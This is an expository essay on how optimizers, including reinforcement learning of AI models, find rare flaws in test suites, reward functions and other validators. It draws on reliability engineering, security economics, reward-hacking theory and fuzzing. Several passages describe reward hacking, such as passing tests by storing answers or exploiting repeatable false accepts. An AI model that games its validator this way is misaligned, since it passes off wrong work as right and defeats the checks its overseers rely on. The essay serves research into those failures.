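# Failure modes that ordinary users never reach but strong optimizers find

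## The assumption that a validator's flaws lie outside normal use

A validator is any program, model or procedure that accepts or rejects work, such as a test suite, compiler, constraint solver or proof checker. A reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's output during training, is also a validator. Most large validators contain flaws, but people trust them because the flaws almost never show in normal use. In doing so, people assume that no person or automatic process is searching for work that the validator will wrongly accept.

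A unit-test suite is a simple example. It runs code on chosen inputs and compares each result with the expected one. Suppose a company checks its programmers' work with such a suite, and one submission in a million is wrong but passes. At 200 submissions a day, this happens about once in fourteen years, so the company has little reason to worry about it. Then the company starts training an AI model to write code, and rewards the model each time its work passes the same suite. A training run can get through a million submissions much faster, and the submissions no longer come from people trying to solve the problem in the usual way. A wrong submission that passes also earns the same reward as a right one, so training makes submissions like it more frequent. The one-in-a-million rate depended on the programmers as well as the suite, so it no longer applies when the model writes the code.

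### Terms

A false accept occurs when the validator accepts work that is wrong. The failure region is the set of inputs or outputs on which the validator gives a false accept or fails in some other way. The ordinary-use distribution is how often each input or output occurs in normal use.

In the example, one in a million is the share of the ordinary-use distribution that falls inside the failure region. That share can be tiny even when the region itself is vast. For instance, a program can pass a test suite by storing the right answers to the suite's own inputs, with no method for working out any others. There is an enormous number of such programs, since each can give different wrong answers on the untested inputs, but programmers hardly ever submit one.

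An optimizer is any process that tries many candidates and keeps those that score well. Examples include a fuzzer (a tool that tests programs with many automatically generated inputs), an evolutionary search, reinforcement learning and an AI agent. Optimization pressure is how far the optimizer moves from ordinary behaviour toward high scores. Researchers measure it by the number of tries, training steps, or KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

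A flaw is reachable for an optimizer if the optimizer is likely enough to trigger it within its budget, so a flaw that is out of reach for one optimizer can be easy for another to find. At a false-accept rate of one in a million, a programmer who makes 250 ordinary submissions a year has about one chance in 4,000 of getting a false accept that year. Ten million tries from the same distribution would yield about ten false accepts.

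### Why the assumption was reasonable

Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, defines software reliability as the probability of failure-free operation "for a specified period of time in a specified environment", so reliability depends on how the software is used. Engineers describe that environment with an operational profile, a concept that John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories did much to establish. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define the profile as a specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies, so "operational profile" is an older term for the ordinary-use distribution.

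A tester who follows the profile draws test cases in the proportions it gives, records the execution time between failures, and continues until the failure rate has fallen to the target with the desired confidence. An input that works may differ from one that fails by a single bit among thousands, and no tester can try every combination, so the tester samples instead. Musa and Ackerman acknowledge, however, that discovering the inputs on which a program fails is outside the domain of reliability measurement.

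In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli point out that software does not wear out, and that it is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification from its first day. Its failures look random only because its inputs arrive at random, so its probability of failure always depends on the stream of inputs.

Within those terms, ignoring very rare faults is sound engineering. The classic evidence is a 1984 study by Edward Adams of IBM, who examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years and traced each to its origin. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, tabulate the results by the average time a user would run the product before encountering the failure.

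| Average years of use before the failure appears | Share of all faults, average of nine products | Share of the failures that a typical user meets |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the other two by multiplying each class's share of faults by how often such a fault causes a failure, then scaling the results to add up to 100%. The two rarest classes contain 61.6% of the faults but cause 2.9% of the failures users see, while the two most frequent classes cause 53.7% of those failures with 1.4% of the faults. The pattern hardly varies between products, with the rarest class making up between 31.2% and 34.3% of the faults in all nine.

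Cobb and Mills recommended testing software the way people are expected to use it. Coverage testing, which tries to exercise every path through a program, is as likely to find a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years of use as one that causes failures often, so most of its effort goes to faults that users will almost never meet. They calculated that testing based on expected use is about 21 times as effective at lengthening the average time to failure. Their advice is good for users whose habits don't change, but it leaves most of the rare faults in place.

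The data set is old, and Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls it tiny but still one of the few public ones with any measure of usage. That measure exists because IBM charged its customers by machine use. A study built on failure reports can only include faults that some customer has met, so the table doesn't show how rare faults can get. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, a 1999 technical report by Brady, Anderson and Ball, derives that large programs, after long testing, have roughly equal numbers of bugs in each tenfold band of rarity over a very wide range. They found good agreement with Adams's tables, where the numbers level off toward the rare end. Beyond the range they derived this for, they expect further defects that will almost never be found in practice.

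### How the assumption drops out of sight

Reliability engineers write down the operational profile, which describes how a system is expected to be used. People who build test suites or grading programs seldom do, so a clean record seems to depend only on the validator, though it may just reflect how little anyone has tried to break it. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe two releases of a large commercial system in which nearly all the faults found in pre-release testing were in modules that later showed almost no faults in operation. One explanation they offer is that the modules with few known faults had received little testing.

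Designers can also overlook flaws that seem implausible to them. Driscoll (2010), in *Murphy Was an Optimist*, notes that designers of safety-critical systems often promise to tolerate all "credible" faults, although their requirements can call for a failure probability of one in a billion for an hour's exposure. Events that rare seldom seem credible, and they are hard to measure by testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions, waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testers also need a separate way to tell whether each answer was right, which is a particular problem for a validator because auditing its false accepts requires a second, better judge.

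A change in how software is used can expose faults without any adversary. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, followed a large operating system for two years after release and showed that the mix of triggers, the conditions that turn dormant faults into failures, changed. Brady and colleagues report from experience that when a debugging team hands its "tested" software to someone else, important bugs often appear quite quickly. In their model, debugging removes the smallest number of bugs consistent with passing the tests, leaving the largest possible number for a later change in use to trigger. They conclude that a tester's failure rate gives virtually no information about a customer whose inputs follow a different distribution.

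Fenton and Neil credit reliability models with accurate predictions only when the models have a reasonable amount of failure data from representative operational use. In a message that Jones quotes, the safety researcher Peter Ladkin argues that once the environment has changed, and past use is no longer representative, earlier tests logically reveal nothing about the new environment. He suggests designing tests that sample both. This works for a foreseeable change such as a date rollover, but it is harder with an optimizer, because the submissions depend on the validator. Nobody can sample them properly until the optimizer has run against that validator, and each repair to the validator changes what the optimizer will produce next.

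Security researchers faced the same problem earlier and tried to include the attacker in the usage profile. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) wanted to measure how far a system stays free of breaches under stated conditions, including attack. They objected that existing security levels at best reflected how extensive the safeguards were. In *On measurement of operational security*, Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues treated a breach as the counterpart of a failure and ran a pilot experiment to see whether the data could be collected. Time is a poor measure of exposure to an attacker, since a skilled attacker gets further in an hour than a novice. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* discusses replacing time with the attacker's effort, which would have to include education,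 skill and experience. Optimization pressure is the equivalent measure for optimizers, and is easier to count.

### Attackers, defenders and a large stock of rare bugs

Each rare bug is harmless to users on its own, but a large number of them helps someone searching for one. In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, imagines a large product with a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours. An attacker called Paddy has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. A defender called Brian has the full source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

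If each of a million bugs appears once per billion hours of testing, testing finds a bug every 1,000 hours on average. Paddy, who tests for 1,000 hours a year, therefore finds one in the first year. Anderson credits Brian with finding 100,000 bugs in that year, and so with a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. But Brian's 10 million hours of testing would find only 10,000 bugs, which makes the chance 1%. After ten years, Brian has about a 10% chance of having found Paddy's first bug, and Paddy has found nine more. Brian does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy, but that isn't enough, because Paddy needs only one bug that Brian has missed.

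The argument depends on there being enough bugs that, in Anderson's words, "different testers find different bugs". Anderson also considers cases where this assumption is weaker. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs 100 helpers, or a grey market for swapping discoveries, but their 100,000 hours are still only a hundredth of Brian's. A single fix may remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler eliminates a class of memory errors. Designers can also make the critical part small enough that they can find every bug in it. Anderson thought this unlikely for commercial platforms, whose makers want to make work easy for application developers. A validator's designers may have more freedom to do it, and some proof checkers are built this way.

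In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor rejects the idea that a defender must be invulnerable to win. Gaynor argues that defenders succeed when breaking in takes more resources than it is worth, for instance because the design forces an attacker to chain several flaws together. This correction is fair, and it partly applies to optimizers. An optimizer also has a limited budget, so a false accept that takes longer to find than an honest solution may never turn up. But trying something dishonest adds no separate expense to a training run, because its owner has already paid for the attempts.

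Anderson's figures also assume, in the defender's favor, that Paddy tests blindly and at the same rate per hour as anyone else. A searcher that learns from each result should need fewer hours, though how many fewer depends on what it is searching for.

### Three kinds of search

Paddy's goal is to find flaws. Compiler developers who fuzz their own compiler have the same goal, as do testers who target the places where faults seem likely. This approach is useful because testing that copies normal use becomes less effective at improving software over time, as Mitchell (2001) observes in *A Software Reliability Model Combining Representative and Directed Testing*. Breaking a validator this way proves that a flaw exists, but it gives much less evidence about whether a process with a different goal would ever reach that flaw.

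Reinforcement learning usually searches for a high score, not for flaws, and it can exploit a flaw without representing the validator at all. The validator's score is the proxy reward, and the score the designer meant is the true reward. Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward in a way that does not gain true reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and the result is the reward, so a wrong answer that the program accepts earns full reward. Whether the optimizer finds such an answer depends heavily on the form of the score. A test suite that gives partial credit for passing seven tests out of ten can lead the optimizer step by step toward a wrong program that passes all ten. If the suite gives only pass or fail, the optimizer has to find the first such program by luck, after which training reinforces it.

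Selection can find a validator's flaws even when the model learns nothing. A user draws many samples from a fixed model, runs the validator on each and keeps the best. This doesn't make any one sample more likely to be a false accept, but the sample the user keeps is not a typical one. Suppose the model produces a false accept once in a million samples. On an easy task, where half the samples are correct, about two in a million of the passing samples are wrong. On a hard task, where only one sample in ten million is correct, ten out of every eleven passing samples are wrong. The model and validator are the same in both cases, and the results differ only because correct samples are rarer on the hard task.

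### Coding errors and specification gaps

A false accept can come from a mistake in the validator's code or from something its designers never asked it to check. If a test suite's comparison routine treats two different results as equal, that is a coding error, because the program departs from its own specification. If no test covers an empty file because nobody thought about empty files, the suite still does what its designers asked, and the flaw is a specification gap. Lyu lists both origins among the human mistakes that put faults into software, which include omitting or misreading requirements and translating them incorrectly into a design.

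Whether a flaw is a coding error or a gap can depend on the specification. If a test suite passes a program that takes an hour to produce each answer, the suite has a coding error if the specification sets a time limit that the suite fails to enforce, and a gap if nobody set a limit.

A validator's excellent reliability record may cover its coding errors but leave out its gaps entirely, depending on how failure is defined. Musa and Ackerman count an output as a failure when it does not meet the requirements, and a late answer only when the requirements specify a time. By that standard, a gap never counts as a failure, however much bad work it lets through. Lyu instead defines a failure as the point when the user perceives that the software has stopped delivering the expected service, which would include any gaps the user notices.

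Coding errors and gaps also need different repairs. A programmer can fix a coding error by restoring the behaviour the specification defines, but to fix a gap, someone must first work out what they meant. Test suites made of a finite list of examples can narrow their gaps but not close them, which is why programs with stored answers are a persistent problem for them. Compilers and proof checkers work from far more exact specifications, so more of their known flaws are coding errors. The most serious coding error in a solver or proof checker is a soundness bug, which lets it accept a false statement. A proof checker with no soundness bugs will still accept a valid proof of a badly worded theorem, so whoever wrote the theorem has to catch the bad wording.

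## Theory: how search and training make rare failures common

This section uses the example of a test suite that accepts certain wrong programs. In ordinary use, a model writes one of those programs with probability e = 10^-6. We vary only how a program is chosen and keep this failure region, the set of wrong programs the suite accepts, fixed.

### Repeated sampling

If the model draws n independent samples, each with probability e of falling in the failure region, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − e)^n. When e is one in a million, this chance is 0.1% for a thousand samples, 9.5% for a hundred thousand, 63% for a million and 95% for three million.

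Whether the user ends up with a wrong program also depends on how the suite scores programs. Suppose half of the model's programs are right, and the suite rejects every wrong one outside the failure region. If the suite gives only pass or fail, about two in a million accepted programs are wrong, as on the easy task described earlier, and drawing more samples doesn't change this.

Now suppose the suite also scores speed, and the wrong programs score highest because they skip some of the work. A user who keeps the highest-scoring program gets a wrong one whenever any sample falls in the region. This happens 0.1% of the time with a thousand samples and 63% of the time with a million.

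### The cost of reaching the region

One way to limit this effect is to optimize less. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) list several such proposals in *Correlated Proxies*, including the quantilizer, which they credit to a 2016 paper by Taylor. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the ordinary-use distribution instead of taking the highest-scoring output. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so a failure region with probability e in ordinary use has probability at most e/q. With e at one in a million and q at 1%, that is at most one in ten thousand, even if every wrong program in the region gets a top score.

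The designer doesn't need to know where the flaws are, only that they are rare compared with q. But the same limit applies to correct answers. If only one program in a billion is correct, a quantilizer with q at 1% raises the chance of picking a correct one to at most one in ten million. A quantilizer therefore works best where good outputs are fairly common and flaws are much rarer.

KL divergence also measures the distance to the region. The smallest change that moves all of the model's output into the region keeps the relative frequencies inside it and drops everything else. For a one-in-a-million region, this is a distance of ln(1/e), or about 13.8 nats. The distance grows slowly with rarity. A region a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as many blind samples to find, but is only 6.9 nats farther away. Moving just part of the output takes a much smaller change. A model that writes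 1% of its programs from the one-in-a-million region has moved only 0.08 nats.

In best-of-n sampling, the user keeps the highest-scoring of n samples. Researchers usually calculate the divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 12.8 nats at a million samples. This formula is exact if scores vary continuously and never tie, and otherwise it is an upper bound. This is because ties can be broken by attaching a random number to each sample. The formula is then exact for outputs and numbers together, and discarding the numbers cannot increase the divergence. If the programs in the failure region outscore all others and the rest tie, the true divergence at a million samples is 8.1 nats. In that case it can never exceed 13.8 nats, but the formula passes that value at about 2.7 million samples and keeps growing.

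Training may require a large divergence from the original model to reach a flaw that a direct search finds easily. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched directly for strings of text that a reward model would score highly. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under an ordinary chatbot. Training a chatbot to produce it 1% of the time would require a divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The chatbot could gain much more reward with the same divergence by favouring the better of its ordinary answers.

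On long tasks, divergence adds up across steps. A model that shifts by 0.0138 nats at each of a thousand steps shifts by 13.8 nats in total, enough to put all of its output in the failure region. Errors can accumulate similarly when a validator scores unfinished work. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* starts from the observation that seemingly harmless errors in such a validator can cause catastrophic failures because generation amplifies them.

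### Hard tasks

A higher false-accept rate causes problems at a much lower task difficulty than in the one-in-a-million case. Suppose a validator accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If a fraction p of the samples is right, the share of accepted answers that are right is p/(p + 0.01(1 − p)).

| Samples that are right | Accepted answers that are right | Average number of samples until one passes |
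|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 2 |
| 10% | 91.7% | 9 |
| 1% | 50.3% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 91 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 99 |

In the bottom row, the model needs about 10,000 samples to produce a right answer. A user who stops at the first accepted answer stops after about 99 samples, and that answer is nearly always wrong.

Drawing more samples and choosing among the accepted ones doesn't solve this. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives an exact formula for a user who picks at random from the accepted answers. Let a be the probability that a sample is both right and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted. The chance of submitting a right answer after n samples is (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n), which never exceeds a/s. The formula assumes that samples for a given task are independent.

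With p at 0.1%, ten samples give a 0.95% chance of success, compared with 1.0% for a perfect validator. A hundred samples give 6.1%, compared with 9.5%, and a thousand give 9.1%, compared with 63%. The validator therefore looks nearly perfect when the budget is small, which hides the ceiling that limits success at larger budgets.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the ceiling using two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each set's original tests served as the validator, and a much larger collection of tests identified wrong programs among those that passed. Passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often. In many cases, they were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling could bring the weaker model up to GPT-4o's accuracy. Much of the difference came from tasks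 with poor tests.

If accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, they also calculated that a user should stop after five attempts or fewer with any of the four language models compared, even if computing is free. They explain this with a simple model that divides tasks into easy and hard. For Llama 3.1 8B, it treats 58% of HumanEval tasks as easy, with 87% of programs correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. In the model, the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

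With these values, a first program that passes is right 84% of the time. If the first program fails, the task is probably hard, so a second program that passes is right only 58% of the time. After two failures, a third program that passes is right 42% of the time. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the user should stop after two attempts. But in the measurements, false accepts rose sharply with more attempts for some models and only gradually for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

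The false-accept rate depends on the model as well as the validator. On three programming benchmarks, Iyengar found that validators accept a larger share of wrong answers when a stronger model writes them. This is compatible with the other finding because a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers. Checking an answer repeatedly may not help, because a wrong answer that passes once tends to pass again. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems passed at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote among judges lowers the ceiling if it multiplies wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. This happened on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

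### What small trials can miss

In the speed-scoring example, a trial with a thousand samples gives almost no warning of what happens at a million. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that this problem is general. They study best-of-n and rejection sampling, in which the user draws samples until one scores above a threshold. As the budget grows, both methods approach the same accuracy:

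ρπ / (ρπ + 1 − π)

π is the share of the model's answers that are right, and ρ is a right answer's chance of getting the very highest scores divided by a wrong answer's chance. When half the answers are right, the limit is 99% if ρ is 99 and zero if ρ is zero. The gains from the first few samples depend on how the validator scores ordinary answers, so they are little help in estimating ρ.

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for rejection sampling, any accuracy measurements up to a given budget are consistent with both a validator whose accuracy later falls to zero and one whose accuracy rises to 100%. They prove nearly the same result for best-of-n, where the two validators' accuracies up to that budget can be made as close as one likes, but not necessarily identical.

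If a higher score always means that an answer is relatively more likely to be right, more samples never reduce accuracy in best-of-n. But a small trial can't show whether accuracy has already peaked or will reach 100%. The speed-scoring suite violates this assumption because it gives its highest scores only to wrong programs.

These proofs concern one question at a time and show that validators can behave this badly, but not how often real ones do. The effect was milder in the experiments. On one school mathematics problem, best-of-n accuracy was almost identical for several AI judges up to three samples, then diverged. Across the whole problem set, a small and a large judge performed equally well at first, and a gap appeared only with more samples.

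### From sampling to training

Reinforcement learning often aims to maximize average reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting model. If the reward is 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones, the exact solution multiplies the odds of an accepted output by exp(1/β).

Suppose the task is so hard that the model never writes a correct program, so only programs in the failure region earn reward. With β at 0.1, the solution multiplies the odds of a program coming from that region by about 22,000, and 2.2% of programs come from it. Halving the penalty to 0.05 raises the multiplier to 485 million and the share to 99.8%.

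If half of the starting model's programs are right, however, false accepts remain about two in a million of the accepted programs, because the solution multiplies right programs and false accepts by the same factor. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as the penalty approaches zero, the solution approaches the starting model's distribution over accepted outputs. They suggest that the ceiling on resampling may therefore also limit training.

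A real training run may not reach that solution, because it reinforces whatever earned reward in a limited number of samples. It also changes behaviour on many tasks at once, so one trick that makes the validator accept wrong outputs on all of them may be easier to learn than a separate correct method for each. A false accept could therefore become common in training even if it would be rare in the exact solution to the training objective.

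Whether an error is repeatable matters a great deal here. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in RLVR. In a common form of this training, the model writes a group of answers to each question and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group average. If errors strike at random, whatever the answer contains, they scale the average learning signal by

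J = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate

The validator in the table above accepts 1% of wrong answers and rejects no right ones, so J is 0.99 and random errors would hardly slow learning, even where 91% of accepted answers are wrong. A particular wrong answer is rewarded only about once in a hundred tries, while a right answer is rewarded every time, so training still favours right answers.

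If the validator instead accepts the same 1% of wrong answers every time, those answers earn the same reward as right ones. Resampling gives the same accuracy in both cases, but training can reinforce only the repeatable error. Gupta and Joshi call a false accept exploitable when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a validator errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. The formula for J covers only random errors, and they call the lack of a similar theory for exploitable errors the largest gap in the field.

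### Average error and correlated proxies

Developers often judge a validator by its average error on ordinary outputs. In the worked example, the suite gives the wrong verdict on one program in a million, so its average error is 10^-6. If training leads the model to write only programs that the suite gets wrong, the average error becomes 1, although the suite hasn't changed.

A low average error is enough only if training can't make any output much more common. If no output becomes more than C times as likely, the average error grows by at most a factor of C. For a quantilizer, C is 1/q. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes two analyses of best-of-n that assume a limit on the validator's mean squared error for each prompt. One shows that average reward may stop growing with n when the model's samples cover the good answers poorly.

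Laidlaw and colleagues build a guarantee on a related idea. They start from a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as that of human drivers or of a chatbot before reinforcement learning. They call a proxy reward correlated if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

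One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars drive among many human ones. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal driving, but the automated cars can raise the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which keeps the highway clear while the cars behind them wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so it barely affects the correlation under the base policy.

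The guarantee is a lower bound on the gain in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It equals the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's outputs, minus 1.

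In the worked example, half of the programs are right and r is 0.999998. Suppose two models each get every program past the suite, a proxy gain of one standard deviation. The first keeps only the accepted programs from its ordinary output, so its χ² is 1 and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.998 standard deviations. The second writes only programs from the failure region, so its χ² is about a million and the bound allows a true loss of one standard deviation. The actual loss is exactly that large, because the share of right programs falls from 50% to zero.

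The penalty term depends on the tiny gap between r and 1, which is hard to measure. An audit of 10,000 ordinary programs would miss the failure region 99% of the time and suggest that r is exactly 1. The penalty term would then be zero, and the formula would wrongly predict that every gain in proxy reward was real.

The choice of divergence also matters. The table shows the cost of moving part of the model's output into the region.

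| Share of output in the failure region | KL divergence (nats) | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 250,000 |
| 100% | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

Keeping only the accepted programs is a real improvement, and it produces a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. Writing 1% of programs from the failure region produces about an eighth of that KL divergence but a hundred times as much χ² divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues favour χ² because it penalizes very unlikely behaviour much more heavily than KL does.

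The theorem requires that the base policy has some chance of doing everything the new policy does. It also measures divergence over all the situations a policy encounters, rather than over its choices in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on the choices alone can give such a guarantee. The two measures are the same for a chatbot that gives a single response, but not always for an agent that takes many steps. Even when divergence is measured over situations, the lower bound may be negative, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an improvement is possible.

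### Heavy-tailed errors

A small share of output in the failure region does little harm if each false accept earns at most one point, but it matters much more if the score has no ceiling. Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

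For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Scores above 100 then occur once in a million outputs. Raising their share to 1% adds about 1.5 to the average score and requires a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Scores above 10,000 occur once in a trillion outputs but are a hundred times higher on average, so raising their share to 0.01% adds the same 1.5 and requires only 0.0017 nats. The same gain requires less divergence when it comes from rarer and more extreme errors, and this pattern continues without limit.

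With a light-tailed score, relying on rarer scores doesn't reduce the KL divergence needed to raise the average. If the chance of a score above t falls as exp(−t), one-in-a-million scores start at only about 14, and using them to raise the average by 1.5 takes 1.16 nats. One-in-a-trillion scores start at about 28, and the same increase takes 1.29 nats.

When the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy can earn very high proxy reward while its true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The result holds even if error and true reward are not independent. It shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds one depends on the details of the run. Kwa and colleagues think the reward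 and the divergence would more likely both keep growing.

The paper also proves a more hopeful result. If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes the best policy's true reward grow without limit.

This result depends heavily on independence. In one counterexample, the true reward follows a bell curve around zero. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad outputs but has a wide random error for middling ones. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails. But the outputs with the highest proxy scores are middling ones with large positive errors, so selecting for higher scores brings the average true reward back to zero.

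Kwa and colleagues sampled rewards from two language reward models, and these looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Other researchers have still measured true reward falling as optimization continues. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error and quality are dependent. Their heavy-tail theorem doesn't apply to a pass/fail validator, because no output can score above 1. But limiting the score can create a different flaw. A trading system with capped rewards, for example, has no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

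### Properties that the proxy leaves out

A gap in the specification can cause failure even when the score has no rare errors. In a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the world has features such as a program's speed and its behaviour on tested and untested inputs. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, and each feature has a lowest possible value.

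Under these conditions, maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it, spend the freed resources on a feature in the proxy, and score higher. The proof requires continuous functions, a proxy that always rises with each feature it covers, and a cost that always rises with every feature.

That doesn't yet mean the result is worse than the starting point, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. It concerns the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have at least a given level of true utility, ignoring the lower limits on features. This set must be closed and bounded, so that pushing any feature far enough either violates the constraint or brings true utility below that level. When the condition holds, optimizing any such proxy can lower true utility to any level,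 provided that some omitted feature has a low enough minimum.

In the 2026 philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the minimum may not be low enough to cause harm. In an example with two features, x and y, true utility is x + y, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. Optimizing a proxy that counts only x leaves x at about 4.25 and y at 0. True utility therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both features start at 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if both start at 2. Compactness holds in both cases.

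The condition is too strong because it excludes any true utility with a worst possible value. If utility can't fall below zero, for example, compactness fails, yet optimizing the proxy can still make things worse. Neth proposes two replacements:

- Minimal Balance requires that every best state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then never gives the best result, though it may still improve on the starting point.
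- Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every affordable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then ends below the starting point.

Actual Balance is plausible for many test suites. Programmers' code usually handles untested inputs tolerably well, and a program that handled them as badly as possible would be worse than the current one, however well it did on the tests. But a pass/fail suite doesn't meet the requirement that the proxy keep rising. Once a program passes every test, getting worse on untested inputs can't raise its score. The argument fits better when the score can keep rising, as it can when it measures speed.

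Neth also stresses that these results describe only where optimization ends, and that estimating how quickly it gets there would require further assumptions about the process. The model includes neither a distribution for ordinary use nor a number of tries, so it can't show whether an optimizer would reach the harmful state within a limited number of tries.

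## Evidence from fuzzing, compilers and constraint solvers

Only experiments can show how many tries it takes to reach a rare failure in a real program, and fuzzing has a long record of such experiments. Fuzzers look for failures directly, so a search for high scores might reach far fewer failures in the same number of tries.

### How fuzzing works

The simplest fuzzer repeatedly runs a program on new random input and records whether the program crashes or hangs. The tester doesn't need to understand the program or know what it should output. But most random input fails the program's first checks, so the fuzzer spends most of its time on the code that rejects bad input. *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021) describes a 1995 study in which Miller's group sent random messages to applications for the X Window System, a graphical interface for Unix. Purely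 random messages hardly got past the code that reads them. As the group made the messages more like valid ones, it reached deeper code and found more bugs.

Many newer fuzzers track which parts of the program each input reaches. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, used one called AFL++, which works as follows:

1. The tester supplies a few sample inputs and compiles the program with a special compiler, which adds code to record which blocks of the program run.
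2. The fuzzer picks an input from its collection, changes it at random and runs the program on the result.
3. If the program crashes or hangs, the fuzzer saves the input for the tester to examine.
4. If the program ran code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to its collection.
5. The fuzzer returns to step 2, often for days or weeks.

Step 4 can make a rare failure much easier to reach. Suppose a bug affects only inputs that begin with a particular four-byte code. A fuzzer that generates bytes blindly gets the code right about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program checks the code one byte at a time, each correct byte lets the program run slightly further, and AFL++ keeps that input and makes new inputs by changing it. A fuzzer that changes one of the four bytes at random on each try would then need about 4,000 tries on average, because it no longer has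 to get all four bytes right at once.

A test suite that gives partial credit can help an optimizer in the same way. But if the program compares all four bytes at once, the fuzzer gets no signal until it gets all four right. Testers can help by giving AFL++ a dictionary of words and symbols that the program recognizes.

### Crashes in everyday programs

Unix programmers once excused weak input handling on the principle that "no real-life input looks like that". Douglas McIlroy, an early Unix researcher, used the phrase in a message that McVoy (2022) quotes on a Unix history mailing list. McIlroy recalls that Dennis Ritchie, who co-created Unix, once gave a 2,000-character line to every program in a standard directory. Many crashed, but nobody was surprised or went on to fix them.

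In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990), Miller, Fredriksen and So reported that they could crash 25% to 33% of the utility programs on every version of UNIX they tested. Their earlier report, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of Operating System Utilities* (1989), describes tests of almost 90 utilities on each of six versions, including one that had gone through commercial product testing. People used these programs every day and assumed they were reliable. That experience is consistent with the crashes, because the test input looked nothing like what users normally typed.

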